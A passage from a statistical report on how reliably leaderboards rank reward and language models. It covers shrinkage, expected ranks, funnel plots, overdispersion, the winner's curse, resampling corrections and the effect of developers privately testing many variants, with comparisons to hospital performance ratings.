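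True scores also tend to cluster in the middle. If 21 true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, neighbouring scores near the centre are about 0.35 points apart on average. Adding more models narrows these gaps without making any score more precise.

### What happens when a table shows only the top models

The running example includes only the best 21 of the more than 100 models that Malik and colleagues evaluated, and the choice of models affects rankability a lot. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some bad reward models on reversed preferences, and three of their low-scoring models got 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1. Adding those three to the table would raise its rankability above 0.99 without helping anyone order the other 21. Removing the top five instead would lower it to about 0.54 (own calculations). A rankability figure therefore means little unless the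 publisher says which models it covers.

Truncation can also make shrinkage move scores in the wrong direction. Shrinkage raises the last model in the table from 72.5 to 73.1 because its score is below the average of the top 21. But that score is probably well above the average of all the evaluated models, and the model may have made the list partly by luck, so its score should probably move down. If all the evaluated models averaged 65 with a standard deviation of 10, the last model would fall from 72.5 to 72.4 and the leader from 84.1 to 83.8 (own calculation with invented figures).

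The problem is worse for a group picked because its members have similar scores. The observed variance among places 8 to 15 is only 0.3, less than sampling error alone would normally produce. Applying the formula to this group would give an estimate of zero for τ² and the same score for all eight models. That would not show that the models are equally good, since they were chosen for being close together. μ and τ² should be estimated from a group not selected by score, such as all the models a developer could realistically use.

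### When shrinkage changes the order

If every model has the same standard error, shrinkage moves each score the same fraction of the way to the average, which doesn't change the order. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, prove that when the standard errors are equal, ranking by shrunken score gives the same order as ranking by the chance of belonging to the true top group.

The standard errors in the running example are so similar that shrinking each model's score using its own standard error does not change the published order, except for places 9 and 10, which are tied at 76.5 (own calculation). Shrinkage therefore cannot settle the order of a leaderboard on which every model answers the same items.

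Shrinkage can change the order of models when some scores are more precise than others, as on Arena, where some models have far more votes than others. Suppose model A gets 84% of 100 items right and model B gets 82% of 2,000. The table below shows both scores after shrinkage towards the average of the running example, with τ² = 8.3 (own calculations).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 2,000 |
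| Observed score | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| Standard error (points) | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Weight on the observed score | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Shrunken score | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| Chance that the true score is above 80 | 41% | 97% |
| Chance that the true score is above 84 | 2.4% | 0.2% |

A leads by 2 points before shrinkage and trails by 2 points afterwards. The chance that A is truly better is about 20%.

### Expected ranks and the chance of being best

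The two-level model also gives the probability that one model is better than another. Write m for a model's shrunken score and v for the remaining variance ws². If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

P(model j is better than model i) = Φ( (mⱼ − mᵢ) / √(vᵢ + vⱼ) )

A model's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities over all the other models. Laird and Louis proposed this measure in 1989. The expected ranks are all close to the middle of the table if the data give no information about the order, and close to 1, 2, 3 and so on if the data determine it.

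A model's chance of being best is the probability that its true score is higher than all the others. The next table gives both measures for five of the 21 models (own calculations, using the average standard error for every model). The shrunken scores assume unrelated errors.

| Place | Observed score | Shrunken score | Expected rank, unrelated errors | Expected rank, correlation 0.5 | Chance of being best, unrelated errors | Chance of being best, correlation 0.5 |
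|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 83.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 86% | 96% |
| 2 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 11% | 4% |
| 8 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 15 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 13.5 | 13.6 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 21 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 19.5 | 20.0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The eight models in places 8 to 15 have expected ranks between 10.0 and 13.5 if the errors are unrelated. Van Houwelingen and colleagues recommend publishing expected ranks as they are, because converting them back to whole places would hide how close they are.

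A model can have an 86% chance of being best without having a statistically significant lead. The chance that another model is better is still about one in seven, which is too high for a 5% test. The probabilities also depend on the assumption that true scores follow a bell curve, and 21 models are too few to check it. Like the rank intervals, the probabilities cover only sampling error.

### The best order depends on the goal

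When some models' scores are more precise than others, the best order may depend on the goal. Statisticians describe the goal with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. If the penalty is the squared error in estimating each true score, the shrunken score is the best estimate, and if it is the squared error in each rank, the expected rank is best. If the goal is to find the models in the true top tenth, it is best to rank them by their chance of being in it.

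These goals can conflict, as they do for models A and B. B has the higher expected true score, so a developer who wants the best average quality should choose B. But someone looking for a model with a true score above 84 should choose A, which is more than ten times as likely to have one. A's uncertainty lowers its expected true score but raises its chance of exceeding 84.

Gu and Koenker use a simulation to show that ranking units by the wrong criterion can miss many of the best ones. In their simulated population, 85% of units have a true value of −1, 10% have 0.5 and 5% have 5, and precision varies from unit to unit. The aim is to find the top 5% while keeping false picks to 10%. Ranking by the chance of being above zero finds 39% of the top units, while ranking by the chance of being in the top 5% finds 69%. The first method does worse because it ranks precisely measured units highly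 when they are almost certainly above zero, even if they are almost certainly not near 5.

Some rankings serve several goals reasonably well. In *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006) compared ranking methods under several loss functions and found that ranks chosen to minimise squared error also did well on most of the other goals, including sorting units into those above and below a cut-off.

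But no single set of estimates is best for every purpose (Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues, 2006, *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*). Shrunken scores, for example, understate how widely the true scores vary. In the running example, their variance is 7.2, compared with an estimated 8.3 for the true scores and 9.7 for the observed ones (own calculation).

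Even the best ranking for a given goal can produce many wrong picks. Gu and Koenker calculated how often a unit picked for the top tenth does not belong there, assuming that all units are measured equally precisely and the true values follow a bell curve. The rankability column was calculated for this report from their ratios of true variance to noise.

| True variance divided by noise variance | Rankability | Share of picks not in the true top tenth |
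|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 30% |

Most of the wrong picks are close to the cut-off. In the last row, four fifths of them are within half a standard deviation of it. A developer who picks one of these loses little quality, but a leaderboard's "top 10%" badge would still go to many models outside the true top 10%.

### The dispute over small hospitals

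Shrinkage already affects how much money hospitals receive. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, a US agency that pays for much of the country's health care, cuts payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. According to *Measuring performance for end-of-life care* (Haneuse, Schrag and colleagues, 2021), the agency divides the readmission rate predicted with each hospital's own effect by the rate expected if a typical hospital treated the same patients. Its model treats the hospital effects as draws from a bell curve, so a small hospital's ratio moves towards 1.

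A common complaint is that shrinkage hides small hospitals with bad results. In the Dutch data on very premature babies, the weight on a typical-sized centre's own result is 0.19, so observed odds of death three times the average shrink to only 1.23 times the average (own calculation on the study's logarithmic scale). Nearly all the centres had expected percentiles between 30 and 70, and the few that clearly stood out were larger centres with low risk.

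The usual reply is that a record based on 14 babies is weak evidence, and that most small centres with terrible figures have mainly been unlucky. This holds only if small centres are no worse than large ones as a group. If they are worse, shrinking them towards the overall average makes them look better than they are, and the analyst can instead shrink each centre towards the average for centres of its size. Van Houwelingen and colleagues describe this extension but did not use it. They note that even if small centres were found to be worse in general, those with poor results would still be a concern.

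Shrinking towards the right average still makes a small centre that really is dangerous look ordinary. As with models A and B, it is better to ask a different question, in this case how likely it is that the centre's true odds are more than double the average. For the centre with tripled odds, that chance is about 18%, compared with 12% for a centre with no record (own calculation). A regulator might reasonably investigate at 18%, although the shrunken estimate of 1.23 looks harmless. More data also helps. With five years of records, van Houwelingen and colleagues could rank the centres' expected death rates for the following year with a rankability of 0.38, compared with 0.23 for a single year (both by their percentile measure).

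Economists often use shrinkage to rate teachers, but it may not pick out the worst ones much better than raw scores do. Gu and Koenker simulated 10,000 teachers, with abilities modelled on test results from Los Angeles, and tried to identify the worst 1%. About 30% of their picks were wrong when they ranked by raw scores, 28% when they ranked by shrunken scores, and 63% when they ranked by p-values.

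In Gu and Koenker's study of 3,230 US dialysis centres, limiting the share of mistakes changed the top group more than shrinkage did. The official scheme gives its top grade to 22% of centres, or 711 of those studied. Gu and Koenker estimated that 43% of these did not belong in the top group, whether they ranked centres by raw or by shrunken death rates. When they required the expected share of mistakes to be at most 20%, only 230 centres kept the grade. A leaderboard could likewise vary the size of its top group with the evidence, instead of always naming ten models.

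### When shrinkage misleads on a leaderboard

The estimate of τ² is unreliable when there are few models. For the 21 models in the running example, the 95% interval for rankability is about 0.77 to 0.93. With five models and the same observed variance, it would be 0.62 to 0.98 (own calculations, assuming bell curves and unrelated errors). Van Houwelingen and colleagues ignored this uncertainty in their estimates, but suspected that allowing for it would lower rankability and move expected percentiles closer to 50.

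Families of near-copies cause a different problem, because the two-level model treats each true score as a separate draw. Seven of the 21 models are from Skywork, and some of them are different sizes or versions of the same design. A large family pulls the average towards its own score. If a developer added 20 near-copies of the last-placed model, the average would fall from 76.7 to 74.7, even though the other models hadn't changed. The leader's shrunken score would fall by only 0.3 points, because its own result has a high weight. With a rankability of 0.5, the same change in the average would lower every other model's shrunken score by about a point (own calculations). Counting each family once when estimating μ and τ² would reduce this problem.

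A model that really is far better than the rest also fits the bell curve badly. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for online experiments at Meta. Ordinary shrinkage corrects each result in proportion to its distance from the average, so it reduces a true breakthrough the most. The paper's method estimates a separate spread for each result, so the correction fades away for extreme results.

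Suppose a new reward model scores 95 on RewardBench 2. With the μ and τ² of the running example, ordinary shrinkage would lower its score by 2.5 points, while the formula of Mudd and colleagues would lower it by 0.3. Re-estimating μ and τ² with the new model included would create another problem, because it would raise the weight for every model from 0.86 to about 0.95. The models in the middle would then shrink less than half as much as before, although nothing about them had changed (own calculations).

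## Funnel plots and when they suit a leaderboard

Unlike shrinkage, which changes noisy scores, a funnel plot leaves them as they are and draws limits around a target to show how far scores would vary by chance. The limits are wider for smaller samples. In *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*, Spiegelhalter (2004) recommended the plot for comparing institutions. It suits hospitals because they treat different numbers of patients. On a benchmark where every model answers the same items, the limits are equally wide for every model, so the plot loses most of its value.

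Medical researchers use a different chart, also called a funnel plot, to look for publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Each point on that chart is a study of the same effect, and a lopsided funnel, with small studies missing from one side, suggests publication bias. Spiegelhalter's plot shows institutions instead, and the warning sign is a point outside the limits.

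### How to build the plot

The vertical axis shows the score and the horizontal axis the sample size n. A horizontal line marks the target p, and the control limits lie on either side of it:

limits = p ± z × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Analysts usually draw two pairs of limits, at 95% (z = 1.96) and 99.8% (z = 3.09). *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) calls a hospital with too many deaths an "alert" if it lies beyond the 95% limit and an "alarm" if it lies beyond the 99.8% limit. An alert only suggests that standards may be slipping, while an alarm may set off a review.

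The formula resembles the one for a confidence interval, but it uses the target instead of the observed score, so an analyst can draw the limits before seeing any results. With a target of 80%, the 95% limits are 72.2% to 87.8% for 100 items and 78.2% to 81.8% for 2,000. Of the two models compared in the previous section, the one that got 84% of 100 items right is inside its limits, and the one that got 82% of 2,000 right is outside (own calculation).

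A funnel plot has no ranks because it compares each point only with the target. It does not order two points inside the limits or show that they are equal.

### Precise instruction following as an example

The 21 models in the running example average 47.0% on the 160 Precise IF items. With that average as the target, the standard error is 3.9 points (own calculations).

| Region | Scores | Models |
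|---|---|---|
| Above the 99.8% limit | Over 59.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (66.3), gemini-2.5-pro (61.9) |
| Between the upper limits | 54.7 to 59.2 | gemini-2.5-flash (57.5) |
| Inside the 95% limits | 39.2 to 54.7 | 15 models |
| Between the lower limits | 34.8 to 39.2 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (37.5), QRM-Gemma-2-27B (37.2), LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 (35.0) |
| Below the 99.8% limit | Under 34.8 | None |

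The three low models and the next lowest, at 40.3, all have Gemma-2-27B in their names. The base model may therefore be the cause, although four related models are weak evidence.

The limits do not sharply separate good models from bad ones. Two models scored 54.4, and one more correct answer would have put either above the 95% limit. Hospital ratings have the same weakness. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge lost one of its three stars because it needed four more of its 417 junior doctors to have signed up to new working hours.

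### When every model answers the same items

All 21 points in this example have a sample size of 160, so they form a single column and the limits are horizontal lines. A list of z-scores would give the same information.

Shared items also make the limits too wide for comparing models with each other, because errors common to all the models cancel out of a model's distance from the average. For M models with equal standard errors and a correlation r between the errors of each pair,

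SE of the distance from the average = SE × √( (1 − r)(1 − 1/M) )

Earlier sections used 0.5 as a plausible correlation, and measurements on language models support it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that the variance of a paired difference was usually close to the variance of one model's score, as a correlation of 0.5 implies. At that correlation, the standard error on Precise IF falls from 3.9 to 2.7 points, and the 95% limits narrow to 41.6 and 52.3. Only 12 models are then inside the 95% limits, and six are outside the 99.8% limits instead of two (own calculations).

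If the target is a fixed outside standard, such as 50%, the binomial limits are correct for each model on its own. But a hard set of items could still push many models below the lower limit at once.

### Where sample sizes differ

Leaderboards based on votes suit the funnel plot better. Arena ranks language models, not reward models, but its vote counts are as uneven as hospital caseloads. Its main text board covered 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Among the top ten, vote counts ranged from 4,273 to 84,375, and published margins from ±10 points to ±3.

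On Arena's board for multi-turn conversations, a Meta model scores 1510 on 2,371 votes and an Anthropic model scores 1509 on 15,595. With an illustrative target of 1500, the Meta model is inside the 95% limits and the Anthropic model is outside them (own calculation from the published margins). The model in first place has the fewest votes in the top ten on both boards. New models have had less time to collect votes and may be better, but a score based on few votes can also be high by luck.

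Arena scores are not percentages, so the funnel's limits have to come from the scores' published errors. For a percentage with a known standard error but no simple sample size, *Monitoring Digital Health Equity Across the Digital Front Door* uses an effective sample size of p(1 − p)/SE². The sample size also needs adjusting when items are related. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* rescales it by a design effect, the factor by which a survey's structure inflates the variance.

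A funnel plot can also show how one model does in domains of different sizes. Each domain needs its own target, because some are harder than others. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with the average of the 21 models, using binomial limits (own calculations).

| Domain | Items | Average | 95% limits | 99.8% limits | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 92.7 | 90.4–95.0 | 89.1–96.3 | 80.5, far below |
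| Factuality | 475 | 76.7 | 72.9–80.5 | 70.7–82.7 | 75.5, inside |
| Safety | 450 | 92.4 | 89.9–94.8 | 88.5–96.3 | 88.1, just below |
| Math | 183 | 71.7 | 65.2–78.2 | 61.4–82.0 | 89.8, far above |
| Precise IF | 160 | 47.0 | 39.2–54.7 | 34.8–59.2 | 61.9, above |
| Ties | 102 | 79.8 | 72.0–87.6 | 67.6–92.1 | 81.1, inside |

Gemini's average of 79.5 doesn't show that the model is outside the 99.8% limits in four of the six domains, above them in two and below them in two. A developer could use such a plot to decide which domains to look into before adopting a model.

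Languages could be treated the same way, but only if they have different numbers of items. According to *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), M-RewardBench translates the first RewardBench into 22 languages with matching items, so the funnel would be flat again. A model's errors would also be correlated across languages, because the questions are the same.

Comparisons on private test sets are the most similar to comparisons of hospitals. If several companies test reward models on their own confidential items, the sample sizes differ and the errors are independent. Miller notes that the usual formula for independent errors works even for two models tested on different random subsets of one benchmark. But the items must come from the same population. Otherwise, a model tested on harder prompts would look worse, and the scores would need adjusting, as death rates among surgeons' patients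 do.

Very small test sets need exact limits. Unlike normal confidence intervals, funnel limits do not shrink to zero width after a perfect score, because the variance comes from the target, but they can still run past 100%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues calculate the lower 95% limit from the binomial distribution instead. They find the smallest number of right answers, y, for which the chance of y or fewer is above 2.5%, and then interpolate:

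lower limit = y − 0.5 + (0.025 − P(fewer than y)) / P(exactly y)

The upper limit is calculated with 0.975 instead of 0.025 and cannot exceed n. With 15 items and a target of 90%, the exact lower limit is 71.9%, compared with 74.8% from the normal formula. A model with 11 right answers (73.3%) is therefore inside the exact limit but outside the approximate one. The exact upper limit is 100%, so even a perfect score would be within the limits (own calculations).

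### More scatter than chance allows

Often far too many points fall outside the limits, which statisticians call overdispersion. In *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling*, Hirsch, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues (2018) plotted how often 56 German medical practices prescribed drugs from the least recommended category. About a quarter of the practices were above the upper limits, and adjusting for the patients' age, sex and illnesses made little difference.

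Spiegelhalter and colleagues give several possible causes. Large samples can make trivial differences significant, institutions may follow different policies, the adjustment for differences between patients may be poor, or some institutions may really be better. Uneven translation could scatter scores across languages in much the same way as poor adjustment. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* describes M-RewardBench as professionally translated, whereas *mR3* (2025) describes it as machine-translated, then filtered by people. If translation quality varies between languages, a reward model could look weak in one of them because of the translation.

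The usual measure of overdispersion, φ, is the average of the squared z-scores. It should be about 1 if chance explains all the scatter and the errors are independent. The multiplicative correction assumes that the formula understates the noise in every score by the same factor, and widens the limits accordingly:

p ± z × SE × √φ

The additive correction instead assumes that the true scores differ, with variance τ², as in the two-level model behind shrinkage:

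p ± z × √( SE² + τ² )

The two corrections have very different effects as samples grow. The table gives the distance, in percentage points, from an 80% target to the 95% limit (own calculations with invented values of φ and τ).

| Items | No correction | Multiplicative, φ = 4 | Additive, τ = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
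| 5,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

As hospitals get larger, multiplicative limits keep narrowing, while additive limits level off. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend additive limits because the scatter among real hospitals often stops shrinking with size. The choice can determine who gets investigated. On their plot of emergency deaths in 168 English hospital trusts in 2006, Mid Staffordshire, later the subject of a public inquiry, was outside the corrected 99.8% limits only with the additive correction. The additive correction reduced the number of German practices above the limits to three.

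For reward models, the multiplicative correction makes sense if items are related, because related items carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The additive correction treats real differences between models as expected variation, which leaderboard readers rarely want.

On Precise IF, φ is 4.1. The most extreme models inflate φ, which widens the limits and makes those same models harder to detect. To reduce this effect, analysts often "Winsorise" the z-scores, replacing the most extreme ones with less extreme values. Replacing the top two and bottom two z-scores with the next most extreme value on the same side lowers φ to 2.8. The 95% limits then become about 34 to 60 under either correction, because all the sample sizes are equal. Only the top two models remain outside these limits, and both are within the 99.8% limits (own calculations).

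The leader's 66.3 is still as strong evidence as before that the model is better than average at following precise instructions. The corrected plot shows whether 66.3 is unusual given how much these models vary. Even φ = 1 would not show that the models are equally good, because equally good models with errors correlated at 0.5 would have a φ of only about 0.5.

Corrected limits are more useful for deciding what to check. England's health regulator used z-scores, along with other evidence, to choose which hospital trusts to inspect. In 2006, inspectors checked trusts' claims that they met certain standards, and rejected 26% of those checked in the high-risk group and 13% in a random group. A leaderboard operator could similarly recheck an extreme result for a wrong prompt format or blocked requests before publishing it.

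### Choosing the target

The average of the 21 models is convenient to use as the target, but it is an odd standard because these models are the best of more than 100. If the target is the 25% expected from guessing, all 21 models are above the upper 95% limit on Precise IF. If a developer needs 50%, two models are above the 95% limits, seven are below and 12 are inside. Even using the median (45.0) instead of the mean would put Gemini 2.5 Flash above the 99.8% limit (own calculations).

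The formula treats the target as known exactly. A developer's current reward model is therefore a poor target, because its score also has sampling error. A paired comparison is better. English hospitals had a similar problem when the government set their infection targets from a single year's count. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases one year and 23 the next, and the 23 became its baseline. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its target three years running.

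### Many points at once

If all 427 models on Arena's board were exactly on target, about 21 would still fall outside the 95% limits by chance, and one would probably fall outside the 99.8% limits. The American company HealthGrades rated hospitals by whether they fell outside 90% limits, giving one star to 10% to 15% of them and five stars to a similar share. Chance alone would put 5% on each side, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues estimated that a third to a half of these one-star and five-star ratings were false alarms.

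For a table of about 25 models, the 99.8% limits match Bonferroni's correction, because 0.2% is 5% divided by 25. With 427 models, the same protection requires a z of about 3.85 (own calculations). Pavlou and colleagues warn that such a strict limit can miss real outliers when there are many units, and suggest instead controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged points.

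The standard procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05/M times its position in the list, where M is the number of models. It flags the model with that p-value and every model earlier in the list. On Precise IF, with the uncorrected binomial limits, it flags the three highest-scoring models and the lowest-scoring one (own calculation). Bonferroni's correction flags only the top two.

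## Why the top score is too high

Flagging the best of many models can produce false alarms and bias the best model's score. A model usually reaches first place through both quality and luck with the items, so its observed score tends to exceed its true score. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the oil.

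### How luck collects at the top

Suppose k reward models have the same true score and the same standard error. Each score is right on average, but the highest one is not, because it belongs to whichever model had the best luck. If every pair of errors has correlation r, then

expected excess of the top score = SE × √(1 − r) × eₖ

Here eₖ is the average maximum of k independent standard normal draws. The factor √(1 − r) removes the error that all the models share, since an easy set of items raises every score without helping any model win. The table uses a standard error of 1.1 points, which is typical of the running example (own calculations).

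| Equally good models | eₖ | Excess in points, unrelated errors | Excess, correlation 0.5 | Excess, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

An excess of 1.2 points is larger than 18 of the 20 gaps between neighbouring models in the running example.

Real differences between models reduce the excess, because a model that is far ahead doesn't need luck to win. For example, two models might have true scores of 80 and 79, each with a standard error of 1.1 points, and unrelated errors. On average, the higher observed score then exceeds the winner's true score by 0.50 points, but exceeds the best true score, 80, by only 0.24. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the difference between these two errors always equals the regret, which is the quality lost by sometimes picking the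 weaker option. Here the weaker model wins 26% of the time and picking it loses 1 point, so the regret is 0.26 points (own calculation).

Correcting the winner's score does not reduce regret. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, picking the highest uncorrected result led to the least regret whenever the options really differed. A correction is useful to a developer who needs to know how well the chosen model will do, for example to decide whether replacing the current one is worthwhile.

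### Estimating the excess by resampling

Nobody knows the true gaps on a real leaderboard, so the formula for tied models gives only a rough guide. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess at every position from the results themselves. Their method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, needs each model's result on each of the N items:

1. Draw m items at random, with repeats, where m is smaller than N. The default is N to the power 0.9, rounded down, so a benchmark with 500 items gives resamples of 268.
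2. Score all the models on the drawn items and rank them. Using the same items for every model preserves the correlation between their errors.
3. For each position, take the resample score of the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark. At the top this difference is usually positive, because the resample's winner tends to be a model that the drawn items favoured.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences at each position and multiply by √(m/N). Subtract the result from the published score at that position.

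The multiplication in the last step is necessary because scores on m items vary √(N/m) times as much as scores on N items.

An ordinary bootstrap, which draws N items, treats a lucky lead as real, as it does in rank intervals, so it underestimates the excess. Drawing a smaller number of items, m, adds noise. Small chance gaps then matter less and tied models have more equal chances of coming first, while large real gaps still stand out. Xu and colleagues prove that this correction removes the main part of the bias as N grows, provided that m also grows but m/N shrinks towards zero. With 500 items, the default m is far from that limit, because it makes chance gaps only 27% smaller relative to the noise (own calculation).

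The same resamples produce a matrix of rank probabilities, which lists how often each model lands at each rank. Xu and colleagues take the range that holds the middle 80% of each model's ranks and use these ranges to form tiers. They go down the leaderboard, adding models to a tier as long as all the ranges in it have at least one rank in common. The first model that would break this rule starts a new tier.

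These ranges describe what happens in the resamples. Unlike the rank confidence intervals built from pairwise tests, they have no guaranteed coverage. The size of a tier also depends on the 80% setting.

### Results on 14 language model leaderboards

Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests how many of 500 real software bugs from 12 projects an AI system can fix. In a snapshot from February 2026, two of the 173 systems tied for first place at 79.2%. The method lowers both scores to 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place system in 26.4%. The leading tier contains 13 systems if the ranges cover the middle 80% of ranks, or 24 if they cover the middle 95%.

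A correction of 0.9 points is large compared with how much the top score usually rises. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were above 1 point. Twelve of the 14 leading tiers contained more than one model. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

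| Benchmark | Items | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
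| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The size of the correction depends on more than the number of items. Tau2-Bench has 114 items each for retail and telecoms, but the correction is 2.2 points for retail and only 0.2 for telecoms, where one model came first in 94% of the resamples.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's items in half 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and used the other to measure how inflated the scores were. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the mean error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Halving a benchmark multiplies the inflation by about 1.4, so the uncorrected 2.38 points overstates the problem on the full benchmarks.

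The correction's effect also varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified it reduced the mean error from 1.96 points to 0.18, but on LiveBench's 50 instruction-following items the corrected score was still 3.2 points too high. On the pooled LiveBench data the correction made the error larger, changing a score that was 0.2 points too high into one that was 0.6 points too low.

Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew the true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average before correction and 0.21 afterwards. The ordinary bootstrap left an average error of 0.46 points and a form of shrinkage left 1.10, although it ignored the correlation between models. The typical error in a single winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the method subtracts the average luck of winners and cannot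 measure how lucky a particular winner was.

The method's proofs also assume that the models form groups with exactly equal true scores and that the items are independent. When one model really is far ahead, the correction can be too large. In a simulated case with a true gap of 10 points, selection inflated the winning score by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points. The resampling leaves out variation from rerunning a model or a judge, and it cannot detect leaked test items or hidden submissions.

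All 14 benchmarks rank language models or systems built on them, not reward models. The method should still work for reward models, because it needs only item-level results. For an average such as RewardBench 2's, the operator would draw the same share of items from each domain. A rough version of the calculation, with normally distributed errors in place of item-level results, lowers the leader's score of 84.1 by about 0.6 points if the models' errors are unrelated and by 0.2 points if their correlation is 0.5 (own calculation). Shrinkage lowered it by a full point, because it pulls every score towards the average, even one with a clear lead over the next model.

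### Submitting the best of many private variants

A correction based on the published table cannot account for models that never appeared in it. A developer can test many variants of a model in private and submit only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Arena. Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

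To measure the possible gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, since each score had a margin of about 21 points, which gives the 17-point gap a z of only about 1.1 (own calculation). But ordinary noise is enough to cause the winner's curse. A developer who published only the higher-scoring copy would gain 8.5 points over the average of the two without improving the model.

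The two sides also disagree about how large the gain usually is. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they give about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. In its own simulation, which started from real Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. LMArena added that this gain fades as new users vote.

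LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes between finding a variant that really is better and finding one with a lucky score. It argues that helping developers find the better variant is part of a benchmark's job. People who use the submitted variant do benefit from that search, but the comparison is still unfair to a rival who entered only once. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average could overtake a stronger one by trying more variants.

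Both sides have an interest in the outcome. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which enters models on it. LMArena said any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes.

A fixed benchmark gets no new votes to average out luck. A reward model that outputs a number gets the same score each time it is run on the same items, so a score inflated by luck stays inflated until someone writes new items. Developers can also run a public benchmark on their own computers as often as they like, without any platform's permission.

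### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its published lead over a given rival stopped being evidence that it has the better model.

Suppose the developer tested k variants, none of them truly better than the rival, and submitted the one with the highest score. A misleading lead is most likely if all k are exactly as good as the rival, so the calculation assumes that they are. Write ρw for the correlation between the scores of two sibling variants and ρb for the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. The variants' leads over the rival then have correlation

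r = (1 + ρw − 2ρb) / (2 − 2ρb)

and the probability that the largest lead has a z-score above z is

P = average over G of [ 1 − Φ( (z − √r × G) / √(1 − r) )ᵏ ]

G is a standard normal variable for the luck common to all the leads, such as a bad set of items for the rival. For a given G, the term with the power k is the probability that all k leads stay below z. The published lead survives k hidden variants if P is at most 5%. A sensitivity curve shows the largest such k for each assumed value of ρw.

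The sibling correlation matters so much because retesting the same model on the same items gives no new chance of a lucky score. A developer with 27 variants therefore gets anywhere from one chance, if they are identical, to 27, if they are unrelated. Yang and Chen found that 27 correlated variants raised the required z-score as much as 5 to 19 independent variants would, depending on the correlation they assumed. The calculation must use the lowest correlation between any two siblings, because a single unusual variant in a family of near-copies still gives the developer another chance.

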